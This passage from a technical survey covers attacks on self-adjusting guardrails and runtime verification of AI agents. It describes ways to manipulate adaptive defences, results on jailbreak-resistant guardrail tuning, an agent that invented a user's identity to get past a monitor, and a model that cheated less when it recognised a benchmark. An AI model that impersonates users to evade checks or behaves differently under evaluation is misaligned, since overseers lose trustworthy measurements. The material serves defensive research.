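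Their later paper, Guirguis, Bestavros and colleagues, in *Reduction of Quality (RoQ) Attacks on Internet End-Systems*, works this out for a web server that protects itself from overload by turning some requests away. A controller sets the share of requests to admit, *a*, by comparing the server's load, ρ, with a target, ρ*:

new *a* = old *a* + K(ρ* − ρ)

K determines how strongly the controller reacts. In the model, the target load is 0.7 and K is 0.01. When a burst of requests pushes the load to its maximum of 1, each step changes *a* by 0.01 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.003, so the share of requests admitted falls by 0.3 percentage points. The burst is brief, but it leaves a backlog, and an overloaded server works more slowly. The controller therefore keeps cutting admissions after the burst ends, and then needs more time to raise them again. The admitted share fell from 87.5% to below 60%, and most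 of the rejected requests came from legitimate users.

To compare attacks, Guirguis and colleagues define an attack's *potency*:

potency = damage / cost^(1/Ω)

For the web server, damage is the number of legitimate requests refused because of the attack, and cost is the number of requests the attacker sends. Ω is the attacker's aggressiveness. At Ω = 1, potency is damage divided by cost, so if 100 hostile requests cause the server to refuse 800 legitimate ones, the potency is 8. At Ω = 2, cost counts for less, and the same attack has a potency of 800/√100 = 80. As Ω grows, the denominator approaches 1 and only damage matters, which describes an attacker who floods the system no matter how many requests it takes.

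The researchers also measured a figure of eight on a real server in their laboratory, whereas the model gave more than 100. They regard the laboratory figure as a lower bound because they had to keep the attacks moderate to stop the server's operating system from killing tasks under severe overload. In the model, they assumed that the attacker knew exactly when the server had recovered. Even the lower figure means that an attacker could do considerable harm while sending a small share of the traffic.

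Such an attack is hard to notice because performance reports usually give averages over periods long enough to hide the swings, and each swing looks like an ordinary busy moment. Unlike normal fluctuations, however, the swings do not die away.

Delay made the server more vulnerable. When the controller acted on measurements about 60 seconds old, it kept admitting requests to an already overloaded server, so potency rose above 18. Guardrails often have far longer delays. A configuring system that reviews blocked messages once a week would respond to an attack days after it began and might keep the new setting long after the attack ended.

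The web server recovers by itself, so an attacker has to keep disturbing it. SAAF's access control, by contrast, took away all of a player's access after six minor violations and had no response that gave it back. If an attacker could make six violations appear under another player's name, that player would stay locked out until a person intervened, and the attacker would not have to do anything more. Automatic recovery limits the harm from one false alarm but makes repeated attacks on the adjustment possible.

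An attack can have high potency even if it does little damage, as long as it takes few resources, so potency is a poor guide when one breach would be a disaster. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems*, instead define a system's resilience to an attack as the fewest resources an attacker needs to force it into an undesired state. Resilience is more useful for a guardrail that protects confidential files, because it measures how much someone would have to do to make the configuring system release one.

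### What the defences cost

One response to a RoQ attack is to make the controller faster. A larger K reduced the attack's potency in both the model and the laboratory, but a large K also makes the controller react to every minor change in traffic, and so less stable on ordinary days. TCP, the internet's main transmission protocol, has a similar tradeoff. It cuts its sending rate sharply when data goes missing and raises it slowly afterwards, so a brief disturbance has a long effect. Raising the rate as quickly as it was cut would reduce the damage, but Guirguis and colleagues point out that connections would then no longer share the network fairly. A guardrail that tightens after one incident and loosens only after a quiet month has the same weakness, and its owner may have equally good reasons for the slow recovery.

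*Limits on the rate of change* work in the opposite direction. Montrieux and colleagues propose capping how many disruptive changes the controller may make in a given period. A cap of three restarts a day prevents an attacker from keeping the service constantly restarting. But an attacker who provokes three restarts in the morning can abuse the system all afternoon without facing any response that requires another restart. A cap is therefore most useful when the changes themselves do the damage, as restarts do. In the web server case, the damage came from staying at a bad setting too long, so slower adjustment would have made it worse.

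*Hysteresis* means using one threshold to make a change and a different one to reverse it. For example, the household's system might restrict the electricity company when it asks for more than 100 meter readings a day and lift the restriction only when requests fall below 60. With a single threshold at 100, a company that made about 100 requests a day would keep switching the restriction on and off. The gap prevents this, but it also prolongs mistakes. A company that normally makes 80 requests a day and once goes over 100 by accident will stay restricted indefinitely, although 80 requests would never have triggered the restriction. The switching rule for the X-15's steering rockets had such a gap, which helped keep the rockets off after noise had lowered the gain.

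Another possibility, which Montrieux and colleagues include among their remedies for deliberate overload, is to suspend adaptation when someone appears to be exploiting it. While adaptation is off, the system's security depends on the settings it stopped at, and an attacker may have chosen the moment. The attacker could provoke a suspension with harmless-looking violations, then begin the real theft once the controller has stopped responding. A suspended system should therefore return to settings that people have already tested, even if those are stricter than users like.

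Guirguis and colleagues consider two further defences for the web server. A fixed limit on how many requests it works on at once reduces the damage, but the limit has to be low enough for the most demanding requests, so the server is often underused. Adjusting the limit automatically would solve that problem but give attackers another adjustment to exploit. The server could also queue excess requests instead of refusing them. The delay is acceptable for some services but makes queuing useless for others, such as online bidding. A guardrail can similarly hold a doubtful email for review, but an attacker can then overload the reviewers.

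The remaining defence is to give less weight to inputs that an outsider can influence. *A Game-Theoretical Self-Adaptation Framework for Securing Software-Intensive Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a water tank that a controller should keep filled to 800 millimetres. An attacker sends false readings of 100 millimetres while the true level is 900. The controller keeps the inlet open, as its rule requires, and the tank overflows. The paper's framework estimates the probability that an attacker has taken over each component and calculates the best response given those probabilities.

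A much simplified version shows how this changes the decision. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the reading of 100 is false and the tank is almost full. An overflow would do 100 units of damage, and a water shortage would do 10. Keeping the inlet open has an expected damage of 0.3 × 100 = 30, while closing it has an expected damage of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The controller should therefore close the inlet even though the reading is probably true. The tank would then run short unnecessarily in seven cases out of ten. The method also depends on the 30% estimate. Zhang and colleagues obtain such estimates from a learned model of the system's running data, and an attacker who controls a component can partly influence that data.

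Comparing independent sources makes it harder to feed a system false inputs. Montrieux and colleagues suggest attaching a level of confidence to each piece of evidence, for instance by checking a user's location through the internet address, nearby phone masts and satellite positioning. The company with the email agent could similarly give complaints from unknown outside addresses less weight than test messages its own staff had planted. That would make it harder for a stranger to loosen the guardrail by complaining, and would also protect a guardrail that learns from its mail against some kinds of poisoning. But new customers also write from unknown outside addresses, so if the guardrail wrongly blocked their messages, they would wait longer for the mistake to be corrected.

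## ENTRUST: software that must justify each change it makes to itself

An organisation that lets software change its own settings may have to convince a regulator, an auditor or its own managers that the changed software is still safe. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method that automatically produces much of this justification, and tries it on an underwater vehicle and a currency-trading system. Neither system contained a language model, but researchers have since begun to apply the same techniques to AI agents.

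### Assurance cases and why they go out of date

In industries such as nuclear energy, air traffic control and medical devices, developers justify a system's safety in a document called an assurance case. It starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Calinescu and colleagues use heating software as an example. The main claim, that the software is safe at all times, rests on three others: that the control function is safe, that the monitoring function is safe, and that the two are independent. Simulation supports the first of these, testing supports the second, and a formal proof supports the third.

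An assurance case written before deployment covers only the configurations its authors examined. If the software later switches to a different one, the old test results describe a configuration that is no longer running. The switch itself can also cause harm, for example by interrupting a transaction, so Cheng and colleagues argue that a system's required properties must hold before, during and after each change.

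There are usually too many combinations of settings and circumstances for engineers to check every possible configuration in advance. Cheng and colleagues point out that the problem shrinks once the system is running, because many quantities that were unknown during development then have definite values. Checking at that stage requires a *model at runtime*, a simplified description of the system that stays linked to it during operation. The link can work in both directions, so that changes in the system update the model and changes to the model alter the system.

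### The seven stages of ENTRUST

1. Engineers build a model of the controller, which follows the MAPE-K loop, and a model of the system it controls. The second model is deliberately incomplete, with blanks for numbers that nobody knows yet, such as how often a component will fail.
2. A program called UPPAAL explores every state the controller model can reach. It confirms, for example, that the controller never gets stuck and that it eventually carries out every plan it makes.
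3. The engineers put this evidence into a reusable template for an assurance argument. They leave placeholders for claims that depend on the blanks.
4. They assemble the controller. A tested interpreter runs the verified models directly, which avoids the errors that translating them into ordinary code could introduce.
5. They deploy the system, preferably in a configuration that is safe whatever the circumstances.
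6. The running controller measures the missing numbers, checks the available configurations and switches to a suitable one.
7. The controller puts the results of that check into the placeholders, which completes the argument for the new configuration.

The last two stages run automatically and repeat after every significant change. The controller keeps each version of the argument, so an auditor can find out why the system was configured as it was at a given time. People can also read the argument before they approve a major change.

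### Runtime probabilistic model checking

The evidence in stage 6 comes from a *probabilistic model checker*, a program that calculates how likely a system is to behave in a given way. It uses a model of the system's possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. In the simplest kind of model, a *Markov chain*, these probabilities depend only on the current state.

Suppose an email agent works through a task in steps. After each step it has a 90% chance of continuing, a 9% chance of finishing safely and a 1% chance of leaking a file. Let x be the probability that it eventually leaks one. The leak happens either at this step or after the agent continues, when the probability is again x, so

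x = 0.01 + 0.9x

and x = 0.1. A risk of 1% per step is therefore a risk of 10% per task. A model checker such as PRISM, which ENTRUST uses, solves similar equations for much larger models. A simulation would only estimate the answer from a sample of runs.

At runtime, the controller repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. If the chance of a leak at each step rises to 2% and the chance of a safe finish falls to 8%, x doubles to 0.2. A system that had to keep the risk below 15% would then need a new configuration.

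### An underwater vehicle with a failing sensor

Calinescu and colleagues' main example is a simulated unmanned underwater vehicle that surveys the ocean with three sensors. It can switch each sensor on or off and change its speed, and it has four requirements:

- It must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels.
- Its sensors must use no more than 120 joules per 10 metres.
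- Among the configurations that meet both requirements, it must choose the one with the lowest cost, which is E + 200/speed in this example. E is the energy the sensors use per 10 metres, so the formula balances battery use against a quicker mission.
- If it cannot find a suitable configuration within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor, it must stop.

| Sensor | Measurements per second | Energy per measurement |
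|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.0 J |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 J |
| 3 | 4, falling to 1 | 2.1 J |

The vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3's measurement rate drops. The two sensors now take five measurements per second between them, which gives 18 in the roughly 3.6 seconds the vehicle takes to cover 10 metres. That would be too few even if all of them were accurate enough, and according to Calinescu and colleagues, only 13 would be.

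The controller puts the new rate into its model and has PRISM check 147 configurations: seven combinations of sensors at 21 speeds each. It discards those that break the measurement or energy limit and picks the best-scoring one from the rest, which uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. At that speed, 10 metres take about 3.1 seconds and yield 28 measurements, so about 71% of them have to be accurate. The measurements use about 77 joules. Switching sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off adds 11, for a total of about 88, well below the limit of 120. The controller switches sensor 1 on, then sensor 3 off, and finally changes the speed.

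The controller then updates the assurance argument. The claims about measurements, energy and cost now describe the new configuration and rest on the new PRISM results. The claim that the vehicle will stop if necessary keeps its original evidence, because verification with UPPAAL before deployment showed that the controller will always stop the vehicle when it needs to. If no configuration had been suitable, the vehicle would have stopped and the controller would have recorded the evidence that none was suitable.

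The controller also periodically switches degraded sensors on for a short time to check whether they have recovered. When sensor 3 recovered, the vehicle returned to its first configuration. A guardrail that tightens its settings after an attack needs a similar test, because blocked traffic alone may not show that the attack is over.

### Currency trading and the cost of checking

The second case study was a prototype based on a European brokerage's currency-trading system. It used six services, such as market data and order placement, and could choose between two providers for each, which gave 64 configurations. At least 90% of runs had to succeed, and the services could take no more than 5 seconds in total. Within those limits, the controller minimised a combination of price and time. If it found no suitable configuration within 2 seconds, it skipped the order to avoid trading on stale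 data.

In one test, the reliability of the market-data provider fell from 97.6% to 90%. The controller switched to a provider with 99.5% reliability, then used the slack to choose a faster but less reliable provider for economic analysis. This met its requirements, but it also shows that an optimiser can use up any safety margin the requirements do not protect. If a company allowed its guardrail a miss rate of up to 2% and a better detector brought the rate down to 1%, a similar optimiser could loosen the threshold until the rate was back near 2%.

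The checks were fast enough for both systems. Before deployment, UPPAAL took less than 12 minutes for each property of the controller. At runtime, checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system, which left the trading system little time to spare. Checking time grows exponentially with the size of the system. Calinescu and colleagues considered their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations, but a guardrail with only ten on-off settings has 1,024.

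Three of the five questions about configuring systems have clear answers for ENTRUST. The controller can choose only among listed configurations, the model checker examines each one, and the controller can return to an earlier configuration or a failsafe. The measure the controller optimises is also explicit, but people have to choose the weights. The question about outsiders is mostly open, because the researchers simulated faults and recoveries but no attacks. For example, a dishonest service provider could perform well until the controller selected it. The researchers also themselves judged the quality of the assurance arguments, and had not yet submitted one to a regulator.

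### Whether the model is accurate

ENTRUST's evidence is only as reliable as its runtime model. The underwater vehicle can keep its model accurate by counting its own measurements, but a guardrail has no way to count the attacks it misses, because a missed attack looks like harmless traffic.

One way round this is to measure the guardrail on examples whose correct answers are known. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests to put an upper limit on each component's failure rate. For example, if a detector misses no personal data in 300 trials, the standard calculation gives 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below about 1%.

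Their method then combines the uncertainties without assuming that errors are independent. Suppose an agent is about to send a summary of two messages, and a classifier gives a 45% chance that the first contains company secrets and a 25% chance that the second does. A guardrail that blocks messages at 50% would pass both. But the chance that at least one contains secrets is 59% if the two are independent and could be as high as 70% if they are not. A guardrail that checked this combined risk against the same limit would block the summary.

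This calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that an attacker's actions do not affect whether components fail. But an attacker who can try many phrasings will look for ones the detector misses, so a detector that misses 1% of ordinary examples may miss nearly all the messages the attacker eventually sends. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest giving such components only trusted inputs or training them to resist manipulation, but they do not test whether either is enough. The second assumption is that the attacker cannot modify the security policy. If an AI system rewrites the policy based on incoming mail, an attacker may be able to influence the policy indirectly. The calculation would then show only that the agent complies with a policy the attacker helped to shape.

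*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies runtime model checking to an agent built on a language model. In one example, a household robot must not leave a lit stove unattended for more than 10 minutes. ProbGuard records how the agent behaves in trial runs, reduces each moment to a few facts, such as whether the stove is on, and builds a Markov chain from them. The model checker PRISM then estimates the chance that the agent will stay safe, and ProbGuard intervenes if that chance is too low.

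| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent if the chance of staying safe falls below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent if the chance of staying safe falls below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The warning is clearly useful, but these results are not a formal guarantee. Wang and colleagues built each model from 30 trial runs, whereas the guarantee for household tasks would have needed between 530 and about 100,000. More runs would not help if the chosen facts left out something important. For example, a model that records only the stove, the room and the time away would not capture an agent becoming careless after several interruptions.

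### Whether anyone can specify "harmful"

ENTRUST takes its requirements as given and relies on other processes to show that they are complete and correct. That is reasonable for a requirement such as an energy limit of 120 joules. But nobody has a formal definition of a harmful chatbot answer, so a model checker has nothing to compare the answer with.

Guardrails can meet this condition for narrower requirements. "No file labelled confidential may go to an external address" is precise enough to check, as in Nguyen and colleagues' VEPA guardrail. Labelling files correctly is then the hard part, because the rule doesn't protect a confidential file that a language model has marked public. A company could also require a miss rate below 2% on a fixed set of test attacks. That is measurable, but the test set then defines "harmful", so the miss rate doesn't account for any harms the set omits.

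Translating requirements from ordinary language into a formal one adds another source of error. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the main bottleneck in formally checking AI agents. In one of the studies they cite, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning in only 24.8% of cases. Newer models may do much better, but a checker still cannot detect this kind of mistake, because it only checks whether the system satisfies the requirement it was given, even if that requirement is wrong.

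A requirement can also cover too little. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of an agent's unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agent often found another, for example by inventing a user's identity to get past a check.

Even a precise requirement can be too weak to mean much. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie et al., 2026) extends runtime checking to conditions that designers did not anticipate. When a simulated ship meets such conditions, the system updates its model, finds the most dangerous situations and changes the controller to avoid them. In preliminary results, this restored compliance in 14 of 20 tests. But one of the two requirements was only that the chance of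 a near-catastrophic approach to another vessel within the next 50 situations be less than 95%, so a ship could meet it and still be extremely dangerous. Readers of an assurance case therefore need to check the thresholds as well as the verdict.

Some researchers have recently tried to find gaps in the argument while the system is running. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes an approach by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy in which engineers list in advance what would count as evidence against each claim, then monitor for it. For the email guardrail, finding a confidential file outside the company would be evidence against the claim that the guardrail stops leaks. The paper's own method then updates a numerical measure of confidence in the claim as such evidence arrives. Monitoring can reveal that a claim is false, but only if someone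 has thought of the relevant evidence and can observe it.

### When a language model is the controller

ENTRUST's controller is small enough for UPPAAL to explore completely. A language model is too large for that, so nobody can show in the same way that a configuring system like Slater's, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to write its rules, will always respond correctly. More generally, *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. AI agents can break all three assumptions, since their prompts, tools and underlying models may change faster than people can update the assurance case.

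A promising alternative is to verify what the language model writes instead of the model itself. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) tests this mainly on a simulated robot that has to visit three places in order. The robot slips sideways on 30% of its moves and has to avoid a moving obstacle. A language model writes a short list of rules for the robot, and PRISM calculates the worst result those rules allow on a particular map. If a requirement fails, the system shows the language model where the rules went wrong, and the model tries again. The system uses a list only if it passes every requirement on the current map. In one illustration, the required probability was 80% and a list reached only 79.3%, so the system rejected it and obtained a new one that reached 82.2%.

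The check was necessary because the first list that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote passed, on average, on no more than half of the examples it had been written for. After feedback and automatic repairs, its lists passed on about 90% of new maps. No list passed on long games of Pac-Man, another of the tests. The system postpones a run if it has no verified list, so a poor answer from the language model causes a delay, not unverified behaviour.

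The same arrangement could serve as a guardrail's write gate. Formal checks on access rules written by language models already work similarly. But Arya and colleagues could calculate the robot's chance of a collision because they had a complete model of its world. No such model exists for what people will type into a chatbot or what harm an answer will do, so the write gate for most content filters would have to rely on tests.

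Verification also takes time. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a review of AI systems that manage telecommunication networks, notes that a check must finish before the control loop needs its answer, which limits how thorough the check can be. Arya and colleagues needed a median of 2.7 seconds to verify an existing list of rules, not much longer than Slater's system takes to write a rule, but 808 seconds to produce a new list. In their tests on mixed sequences of maps, lists prepared in advance were enough at least about 85% of the time. A company could similarly prepare and verify several stricter guardrail configurations before an attack. The configuring system could then switch to one within seconds while it worked on a more precise response.

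## Choosing guardrail settings by automatic search

People usually choose a content filter's settings by trying them out, and an automatic search does this in bulk. It needs a list of permitted settings, a collection of test prompts and a score that turns the results into one number. The search program picks and tests one setting after another, records each score and keeps the setting that scored best. Machine-learning engineers already tune model training this way.

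In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) used Optuna, a standard search tool, to tune a guardrail. The study is a small proof of concept from a master's programme, but larger systems can have the same flaws.

### Forty-eight configurations

The protected system was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model that Abdulkadir left unchanged. The guardrail had two parts. The first was four optional snippets for the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Two snippets told the model to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules, and two told it not to write malware. The second part was a filter that used a classifier to estimate the probability that an exchange was harmful, and replaced the response with a standard refusal if the estimate reached a threshold. Each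 snippet could be on or off and the filter had three modes, which gives 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations.

The tests consisted of 50 requests for malicious code, 50 well-known jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts. Abdulkadir combined the results into a score, where lower is better:

score = 0.4 × malware success rate + 0.4 × jailbreak success rate + 0.1 × share of harmless prompts with a response flagged as harmful + 0.1 × response time

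Abdulkadir first ran every configuration on all 150 prompts. Optuna then ran 24 quick trials with 10 prompts of each kind, and the five best configurations went through the full tests. These are some of the results from the full search:

| Snippets | Filter mode | Malware success | Jailbreak success | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| None | "Mild" | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
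| None | "Strict" | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Both jailbreak, one malware | "Mild" | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.16 |

The measured jailbreak success rate was 0.90 or higher in almost every configuration, and the lowest rate was 0.88. Abdulkadir concludes that simple reminders and a general-purpose classifier are not enough to protect the model.

Optuna found configurations about as good as the best from the full search in roughly an eighth of the time. The study did not compare Optuna with random choice, so this is weaker evidence for Optuna than it seems. A random selection of 24 different configurations from the 48 would include at least one of the five best more than 97% of the time.

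The filter modes have misleading names. "Strict" blocks a response at an estimated probability of 0.8 and "mild" at 0.5, so "mild" blocks more. Averaged over the combinations of snippets, malware requests succeeded about 50% of the time with no filter, 47% with "strict" and 44% with "mild". The names didn't affect Optuna, which used only the scores. But a person or a language model trying to tighten the guardrail after an attack might switch from "mild" to "strict" and loosen it by mistake. Wang and Li's platform has a similar problem, because its "high" threshold of 0.7 catches the least, while "high" sensitivity means catching the most.

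### One classifier as filter and judge

The same classifier filtered responses and judged whether each attack had succeeded. Suppose the model writes working malware in a form the classifier does not recognise, and the classifier puts the probability of harm at 0.1. The filter lets the response through and the judge counts it as safe, so the search cannot detect the mistake. The search may even favour snippets that lead the model to write more malware of this kind, because they lower the measured attack success rate.

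The classifier also appears to have made the opposite mistake, scoring refusals as harmful. In "mild" mode, the filter replaced every response that scored 0.5 or more with a refusal, yet the judge still counted about 44% of malware requests and 90% of jailbreaks as successful. If the judge used the same cut-off as the filter, all of the responses it counted as successful must have been refusals. The classifier scores the prompt and response together, so an alarming prompt can make even a refusal look harmful. The high jailbreak rate may therefore reflect the wording of the prompts more than the model's responses.

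Abdulkadir acknowledges that the filter and the metrics share any blind spot and suggests using separate models or human evaluation. Reading a few dozen of the responses counted as successful could have shown whether they were refusals. The same weakness can do more lasting damage when a deployed guard model helps select its own training data, because its mistakes can carry over into the next version.

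### Why the winning score is too good

Even with a perfect judge, the best score in a search is usually better than the setting deserves. Suppose 24 settings all have a true attack success rate of 0.45, and each faces its own random sample of 10 attacks. Any one setting has about a 10% chance of letting through two attacks or fewer. The chance that at least one of the 24 does so is

1 − 0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.92

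On average, the lowest score would be about 0.16, so the search would appear to have cut successful attacks by almost two thirds even though every setting is equally good. This is *selection error*: the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be low partly by chance.

The error is smaller when all the settings face the same prompts, as they normally do in a search. Some attacks work against nearly every setting and others against none, so only the remaining attacks can distinguish the settings. If three of the ten attacks always succeed, four always fail and three succeed half the time, the average success rate is still 0.45, but no setting can score below 0.30, and the best of 24 will almost always score exactly 0.30. Abdulkadir's full results show a similar narrowing. The malware success rates have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across configurations, whereas chance alone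 would produce about 7 points if each configuration were tested on a separate sample of 50 prompts.

Even when every setting is tested on the same ten attacks, those attacks may happen to be easy to stop, which makes every setting look better than it is. The remedy for both problems is to retest the winner on prompts that weren't used to choose it. Abdulkadir retested five finalists on 50 prompts of each kind, but these probably included the original ten. Fifty prompts is also a small sample. If the true rate is 0.45, the measured rate can easily be 14 percentage points too high or too low.

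### What the weights sacrifice

Abdulkadir chose the weights by hand. They make a fall of 1 percentage point in malware success worth a rise of 4 points in flagged harmless prompts. Two of the configurations in the table above show the effect. If the score uses the rates as they stand and leaves out response time, the "strict" filter without snippets scores

0.4 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.544

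and the "mild" filter with three snippets scores

0.4 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.544

Doubling the weight on harmless prompts would make the "mild" configuration win, and raising the weight on malware to 0.5 would favour "strict". On this version of the score, at least five configurations are within 0.004 of the best, and the outcome of a single malware prompt can change the score by 0.008. The choice among them therefore depends on the weights and on chance.

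An automatic search gives no weight to anything its score leaves out. Abdulkadir uses flagged responses to harmless prompts as a rough proxy for over-refusal, but a polite refusal of a harmless question should not normally be flagged as harmful. If the judge is accurate, a guardrail that refused everything would therefore get an excellent score and be fast as well. Abdulkadir's 48 configurations did not include such a guardrail, but a search that could write its own snippets might well find one.

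### Hard limits instead of weights

A weighted score allows any amount of one harm if the other terms improve enough. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, set a hard limit instead. Their guardrail is a language model that reads an input or a response and answers "block" or "allow". They tune its system prompt because many commercial models do not provide the probabilities needed to set a threshold. The user chooses the highest acceptable miss rate, and the search looks for the prompt that allows the most harmless material without exceeding that rate.

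Jawad and colleagues use separate data for writing prompts, certifying them and testing the final choice. Their simpler method generates 20 candidate prompts and calculates an upper bound on each one's true miss rate. It discards any candidate whose bound is above the limit and chooses the most permissive of the rest. If none qualifies, it returns no prompt.

The bound accounts for the number of candidates to guard against selection error. To keep the chance of wrongly certifying any of the 20 candidates to at most 10%, the method allows a 0.5% chance for each. A single candidate would have to stop 22 test attacks without a miss to show a miss rate below 10%, since 0.9²² is just under 0.10. With 20 candidates, each would have to stop 51. By the same calculation, stopping all 10 attacks in a search over 24 settings would have shown only that a setting's true attack success rate was below about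 42%.

Their second method repeatedly rewrites prompts based on the results. This creates a further risk, because a search that repeatedly uses scores from the certification data will gradually fit that data. To limit this, the method rejects prompts that fail on the training data without testing them on the certification data, returns only limited or rounded results for the rest, and stops when it has used up its allowed access to the certification data.

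These are results for indirect prompt injections from the BIPIA benchmark, with GPT-4o mini as the guardrail:

| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised prompt | 60% | 90% |
| GEPA, an ordinary prompt optimiser | 33% | 90% |
| ProTeGi, another ordinary optimiser | 19% | 80% |
| Fixed set of 20, limit of 20% | 12% | 86% |
| Repeated rewriting, limit of 20% | 11% | 86% |
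| Repeated rewriting, limit of 10% | 2% | 58% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the final test data. Under the stricter limit in the last row, the guardrail blocked 42% of harmless inputs. Repeated rewriting found a certifiable prompt in all 12 prompt-injection experiments, while the fixed set contained none in 4 of them. But certification does not guarantee the best prompt. In tests on leaked system prompts, an ordinary optimiser called MIPROv2 both missed fewer attacks and allowed more harmless responses than repeated rewriting did.

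The guarantee applies only if future inputs resemble the certification data and the underlying model stays the same. It also does not cover repeated attempts at the same attack. When Jawad and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts per attack, the miss rate reached 80% with GEPA's prompt but stayed at 7% or below with the rewritten prompt that had the 10% limit. This result is encouraging, but a more inventive attacker could get past the guardrail more often.

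*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) sets a hard limit on false positives rather than on missed attacks. In this system, developed at Oracle, an AI agent improves the prompts of a guardrail for other agents. It reads the guardrail's failures, proposes a change and tests it, using 2,200 samples separate from the final benchmarks. The agent tries to maximise the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless cases allowed, but the false positive rate must not exceed 1%. A prompt that caught 95% of attacks with 3% false positives would therefore lose to one that caught 60% with 1%. The finished prompts also instruct the guardrail to allow uncertain cases.

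For one of the three models tested, the complete system reduced the attack success rate from 27.1% to 4.8% with little change in the agents' useful work. Kachuee and colleagues did not compare the tuned prompts with untuned ones, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. They used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to draft the policies for each application, and warn that developers must check such policies before using them.

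A limit on misses suits a company that fears leaks more than delays, and a limit on false positives suits one whose staff would switch off an intrusive guardrail. In either case, the search will tend to choose settings that produce as many of those errors as the limit permits, much as ENTRUST's controller used up its spare reliability.

Kachuee and colleagues also prevented the agent from altering the evaluation that checked its changes. All three searches ran before deployment, so outsiders could not steer them through live traffic. Attackers can still study the public test collections and look for attacks those collections omit. Restoring an earlier prompt or filter mode undoes a bad choice, but someone first has to notice that the new one performs worse in use than it did in testing.

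### Models that recognise tests

Tuning on tests also assumes that the protected model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are being monitored. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 faced a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

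If a guardrail stopped half the cheating in both testing and ordinary use, 3.5% of test runs would end in undetected cheating, compared with 17% of runs in ordinary use. A search that limited undetected cheating to 5% of test runs would accept that guardrail. Retesting on fresh prompts would not reveal the higher rate if the model recognised those prompts as a test too.

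## Access rules written by language models

A search like Abdulkadir's chooses among settings that people have listed, whereas a language model can write access rules itself from a sentence such as "nurses may read prescriptions but not change them". An *access policy* is a set of such rules, which determine who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions. Cloud accounts, hospital records and AI agents' tools all depend on these policies. Writing them in code takes time and expertise, so companies have good reason to give the work to a model.

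### A valid rule that permits too much

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, use the example of a musician who shares her new album through a web app. In ordinary words, her policy for downloads is:

- Members of the band may download any track.
- The producer may also download any track.
- Nobody may download a track that is under embargo.
- The app refuses all other download requests.

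In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, the first and third rules look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"downloadTrack", resource)
when { resource.album.band.members.contains(principal) };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"downloadTrack", resource)
when { resource.underEmbargo };
```

The *principal* is whoever makes the request, and the *resource* is the track. A `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the fourth rule needs no code.

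A model could instead give each user a role and write the first condition as `principal.role == "band member"`. This would let a member of any band on the app download the album, even though it looks closer to the English sentence than the correct version does. Cedar's validator would accept it, because the validator checks only whether the terms in a rule exist and have the right types. It has no access to the sentence the rule is supposed to express.

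### Four recurring failures

Rego is the policy language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for making access decisions. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) compared two ways of having Anthropic's Claude write Rego from 372 English sentences. In the baseline, Claude received one sentence and a short prompt asking for valid code that refuses requests by default.

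In the structured method, Claude first split the sentence into a decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. A program checked these parts against the organisation's own vocabulary before Claude wrote the rule. Claude then had up to three rounds to correct errors reported by the compiler and a style checker. The program also looked for phrases such as "their own records" or "pending", and flagged the code if it had no matching condition.

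Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe four failures that recur when a model writes rules directly:

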